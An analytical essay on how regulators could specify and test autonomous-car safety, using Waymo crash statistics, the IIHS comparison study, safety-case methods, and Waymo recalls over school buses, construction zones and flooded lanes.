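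The argument is strong when applied to the ten-times rule. Suppose Car B's fleet would drive a billion miles a year. With the figures above, human drivers would cause 250 serious injuries over that distance and Car B 125. Waiting five years for a car that is ten times safer than the average driver would therefore lead to 625 more serious injuries over that period than approving Car B now. The better car would then cause 25 a year, 100 fewer than Car B. Waiting would therefore reduce total injuries only if approving Car B now would delay the better car by more than six years. That might happen if a manufacturer with permission to sell had little reason to improve its product. A standard that rises on a published timetable would address this problem with fewer injuries than a long ban.

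The argument supports Car A much less strongly. A regulator could let it drive everywhere except near schools and leave those streets to human drivers. This would protect the children and lower the average over all the miles from 2.45 injuries to 1.95, because human drivers are safer on those streets than Car A is. Koopman and Widen's requirements and RAND's concern about delay conflict only when nobody can separate the dangerous part of the driving from the rest.

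RAND's result also assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they are introduced, which is hard to establish beforehand, and its total does not show whose lives are saved or lost. The woman on the pavement may be among those saved, but she may instead be among those newly at risk, and Hansson said that this kind of total could not justify her exposure.

The hardest case is a car that makes most people safer and one group less safe on the same streets. Suppose robotaxis would prevent 100 serious injuries a year in a city but cause two more to wheelchair users, because their classifier recognises wheelchairs late. Restricting where the cars drive won't help, since wheelchair users may be on any street. A net-risk standard would allow the cars, while under the British draft the decision would depend on whether two injuries are "disproportionate". If the maker can fix the classifier in three months,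 I think it should have to do so before deploying the cars. The delay would mean about 25 more injuries to other people, which is already a lot of harm to accept to protect a right. If the fix takes ten years, the delay would mean nearly 1,000 more injuries, and I doubt that many wheelchair users would insist on waiting. Because wheelchair users are a small share of the people a car meets, a comparison of overall crash rates could miss the fault for years.

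## Checking a system against the definition

Suppose a regulator has finished the specification, which limits deaths per mile, sets a speed for passing parked vans and ranks the rules that can conflict. An examiner then has to find out whether a particular car meets it. A formal proof can show that the car follows the distance rules, as long as the proof's assumptions hold on the road. For the other requirements, she needs evidence of how the car drives, and its driving record is the obvious place to start.

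### How many miles without a death?

If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−λn). That chance drops to 5% when λn reaches 3, so an examiner who sees no deaths in n miles can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Traffic in the United States kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 525 million. To show that its cars are ten times safer than human drivers, as Families for Safe Streets wants, a company would need 2.5 billion miles without a death.

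By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's own safety statistics. That is more than 250 million, but the statistics put deaths and serious injuries in one category, so they don't show whether anyone died.

The total also covers many versions of the software. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drives about 50 million miles in three months. If a release stays in use for three months and nobody dies, the upper bound for that release is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. Combining the miles of all releases gives a smaller upper bound, but that bound is valid only if new software is about as safe as old software. The August 2025 release was less safe around school buses than earlier software.

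### Robotaxi crash data

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a system's rate can be compared with the human rate sooner. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because with 3 observed crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, still 86% below the human figure. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was injured and 86% fewer in which a cyclist was injured. Its counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

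Waymo compiles these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and journals have reviewed its methods. According to Waymo, the latest reviewed paper covers 56.7 million miles and shows reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

The figure of 68% fewer crashes comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is a preprint submitted to a journal. The study started from the crash reports that operators must send to NHTSA, which include scratches that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo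 car without a driver. Waymo's cars had driven 50 million miles by then, the end of 2024. The comparison group was everyone who drove in the same urban areas in the same years, about 222 billion miles, and the study left out freeways for both groups.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
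| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Car is hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is solid, but the two bottom rows, which matter most on the street with the van, don't show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than people. The death figures don't settle this either. Waymo had no deaths, while human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none about one time in three.

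The size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and includes only crashes in police records. Waymo's own rate also differs, at 0.67 in its statistics and 0.31 in the IIHS study, because the company counts every alleged injury. The resulting reduction is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the IIHS method. Both are large, but a specification requiring an 80% reduction would have to state which method the examiner should use.

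Some of the remaining differences can't be corrected with the available data. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to show how much this matters. Thirty-one of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Teoh and colleagues accept that this is a real benefit to the public, unless empty robotaxis add to traffic. They compared only Waymo with human drivers because other companies publish little or no mileage.

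They also caution that a fleet is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do, since the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A specification that requires a competent and careful driver needs a different comparison.

### The same crash with an attentive driver

Nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers from public records, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Engineers instead use a model of an attentive driver. Waymo calls its model "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON, and uses it to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. To make this kind of comparison, engineers reconstruct a dangerous situation, replace the automated car with the model driver, and calculate whether that driver would have crashed and, if so, at what speed.

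The answer depends heavily on when the model driver reacts. In Waymo's model of the Santa Monica crash, an attentive human hits the girl at about 14 mph, compared with just under 6 mph for the car. If both brake from 17 mph at the 6 m/s² used earlier, the human only has to start braking about a third of a second later to produce that difference. Choosing that moment means deciding when an attentive person would have seen the girl and understood that she was going to keep running. An examiner should therefore ask for results across a range of reaction times.

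Engineers can also simulate dangers that the fleet has rarely met, without endangering anyone. The 3/n rule also applies here, so three million simulated passes of the van without a collision would show that the chance of one is below one in a million per pass, but only for the simulated children. In the earlier calculation, a car passing 1.5 m from the van at 11 km/h could cope with any child who moved at up to 2 m/s. If the simulator contains only such children, the car will avoid a collision in every run, and the examiner will learn nothing about a child who runs at 3 m/s. She can partly check the simulator by replaying recorded near misses in it and comparing the outcomes, but she needs recordings that include running children.

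### Arguing one claim down to its evidence

Neither a crash record nor a simulation is enough to approve new software. Waymo states that its crash statistics show a benefit, but that before a public release it uses a safety case to decide whether the software is safe enough. In a safety case, the manufacturer divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that an examiner can inspect.

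Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, extend this method to moral choices. Their "ethics assurance case" requires a manufacturer to

1. define the ethical requirements;
2. preserve their intent as engineers turn them into detailed design;
3. show that the car satisfies them;
4. keep the car safe, and find and correct any new behaviour that conflicts with them.

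To connect principles with engineering, Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles", each of which gives priority to reducing certain risks. An "exposure" profile protects a chosen group first, such as children. "Fairness in improvement" reduces everybody's risk by a similar amount, whereas "fairness in outcome" aims to leave everybody with a similar risk. The choice of profile affects the hardware and the software. A more sensitive detector misses fewer children but makes the car brake more often for objects that aren't there, which endangers people travelling behind it. They want the manufacturer to document such a trade-off and tell the public about it.

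A manufacturer might claim that its car seriously injures no more than one pedestrian per million passes of a parked vehicle. In the earlier example of the street with the van, a pedestrian stepped out 8 m ahead on one pass in 100,000, and 4 m ahead equally often. A car passing at 20 km/h seriously injured about 0.5 people per million passes. The claim therefore holds if four narrower claims are true.

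| Narrower claim | Evidence | Injuries per million passes if the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows to 20 km/h beside a vehicle that hides the pavement. | Driving logs | 0.8, if it passes at 30 km/h one time in five |
| It brakes within 0.5 s of the pedestrian appearing. | Track tests with a dummy | 0.9, if it needs 1 s |
| People step out no more often than assumed. | Counts from street video | about 2, if they do so four times as often |
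| The injury curve fits the people on this street. | Crash and hospital records | unknown for children |

Setting out the argument this way shows the examiner which assumptions to check. The claim survives an error in either of the top two rows, but may not survive errors in both. It fails if people step out four times as often as assumed, which could easily happen outside a school. There the manufacturer would have to slow the car further. At 10 km/h, the car would stop in time in both cases. The bottom row is a gap in the evidence because Monfort and Mueller's curve excludes everyone under 16, so the manufacturer has supported its claim only for adults.

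None of this evidence justifies the limit of one injury per million. Menon and Alexander treat that justification as a separate claim. The manufacturer has to show that its ethical requirements are adequate and fit the law and social norms where the car drives. It can cite regulations, public consultations and accepted practice. The examiner gets a record of who chose the limit and why.

An obvious weakness of their method is that it prescribes no moral principles beyond compliance with human rights law. In several of their examples, the developers only want to protect their reputation or reduce insurance costs. A manufacturer could write an excellent ethics case for a car that favours its passengers over everyone else. The examiner would at least know about the preference and could reject the car for it, whereas formal verification would only confirm that the car behaves as specified.

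A manufacturer that wants approval also has little reason to look for claims it has left out. The table above has no row for a person in a control room giving the car wrong information, which happened beside a school bus in Austin in January 2026.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm, the sign that swings out from its side. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA lists this as the first known case. The missing requirement, as described earlier, was a rule for whether waiting for the bus or keeping out of its way takes priority.

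Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, but people outside the company found many of the others. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). The news led the Austin school district to review video from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported anything.

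Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that they had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025)). Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined and claimed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

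That claim may be true. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's buses recorded thousands of illegal passes that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the comparison requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. The comparison also has limited relevance, because the law requires every driver to wait, whatever other drivers do.

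The repair seems to have reduced the incidents but not stopped them. By 23 January the district had documented 23 incidents, four more than in November (Education Week, 2026). At 1.5 a week, even six school weeks would have added nine. On 25 March another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo says it has had no citations since that month.

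One of the later incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hit. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary.

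The car had stopped correctly, so it would have passed a software test that ended there. It lacked a rule for when a remote assistant's answer may override a stop. Such a rule could let an assistant make the car more cautious immediately, but require a second confirmation before the car moves past a possible school bus. The recall could not have supplied this rule, because its remedy dealt with the car's judgment that it was in the way. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and expects NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

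### Roadworks and flooded lanes

The recall over roadworks followed a similar course. On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone on a freeway, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. These measures were not enough. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

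According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise that they were entering a construction zone, or both. An examiner would want to know which. If the car recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid another hazard, its rules were in the wrong order. If it did not recognise the construction zone, the order may have been right, but the car failed to apply it.

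The repair covers both possibilities. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that has entered a zone. Its initial report to NHTSA, of 17 June, had described the remedy only in general terms. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, finished updating the cars on 29 June, and filed its amended report on 2 July. That was too soon to show that the repair held, since the April measures had also looked sufficient until 18 May.

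A third recall shows another way to deal with a gap. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, even if the water was too deep to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's recall acknowledgement. These changes narrow the operational design domain, so the cars are less likely to encounter a flood they still can't handle. This is a reasonable temporary measure if the weather forecasts are accurate.

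### Tests of "behavioral competencies"

NHTSA wants to find more of these faults before cars reach the public. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and develop tests to measure them. It plans to ask the public and the industry for comments first, and to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Recalls and investigations of individual faults would continue. Later in July the agency said it was speeding up the work, but the standards are still under development, according to Streetsblog, so American manufacturers do not yet have a federal competency test to pass.

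A test for school buses could have the car approach a stopped bus with flashing lights. The car would pass the test if it stopped and stayed stopped until the lights went off. This would be better than a phrase like "appropriate caution", because any two examiners would give the same result. It would also check the outcome, whatever method the manufacturer used to achieve it.

But the cars that failed in Austin might well have passed. The August 2025 fault appeared only when the software classified the car as in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and a test on an empty track might never trigger that classification. The car on East Oltorf Street would have passed if the remote assistant had answered correctly. The test's designers would have had to anticipate these faults to catch them.

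Repeating a test helps only if the fault can appear in it. Suppose a fault shows up in 1% of encounters with school buses. A car with this fault will pass 30 realistic tests in a row 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), and the examiner would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%. If the fault appears only when a second priority vehicle is present, and the tests never include one, no number of tests will reveal it.

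A regulator also cannot list every combination of circumstances. If ten features of a street can each take three values, such as dry, wet or icy, there are 59,049 combinations. Examiners can choose combinations at random and keep them secret, so that a manufacturer cannot tune its software to the tests. But they can only vary features that somebody has listed. Streetsblog's proposal to test exceptional situations, such as orders from police officers, would make the list longer and better, but it would still be finite.

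### Looking for faults nobody listed

Monitoring cars in service solves part of this problem, because real streets produce combinations that nobody thought of. It also allows a rough estimate of how much remains to be found, using a method from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing that counts the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a company has logged 200 occasions when its cars did something wrong, and 14 of them were each the only one of their kind. Then about 14/200, or 7%, of the next such events will be of a kind the company has never recorded. The estimate assumes that the streets and the software stay the same, and it doesn't predict how serious the new kinds will be. Even so, a high figure is a good reason not to expand the service yet.

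Monitoring can also show whether a repair has worked. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two school weeks without a violation was only 5%, so two such weeks would have been fair evidence of improvement. To show that the rate had fallen below one violation a year, assuming 36 school weeks, the district would have needed three school years without a violation. But monitoring reveals each fault only after the car has exposed somebody to it.

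The official data are poorly suited to this work. Operators report crashes to NHTSA, so the data omit cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Even for crashes, Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents and read the descriptions by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want operators to report their mileage by month and location, and NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash. With those changes, a rise in one city's crash rate could show up within weeks instead of years.

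Counting violations also requires a rule that clearly defines them. The Austin district could count 23 violations because Texas law defines the offence and the district's buses carry cameras that record it. If a car passes the van at 30 km/h and no child steps out, no camera on the street records a violation. The car logs its speed and its distance from the van, but an examiner can search the logs for passes that were too fast only after someone has set a threshold.
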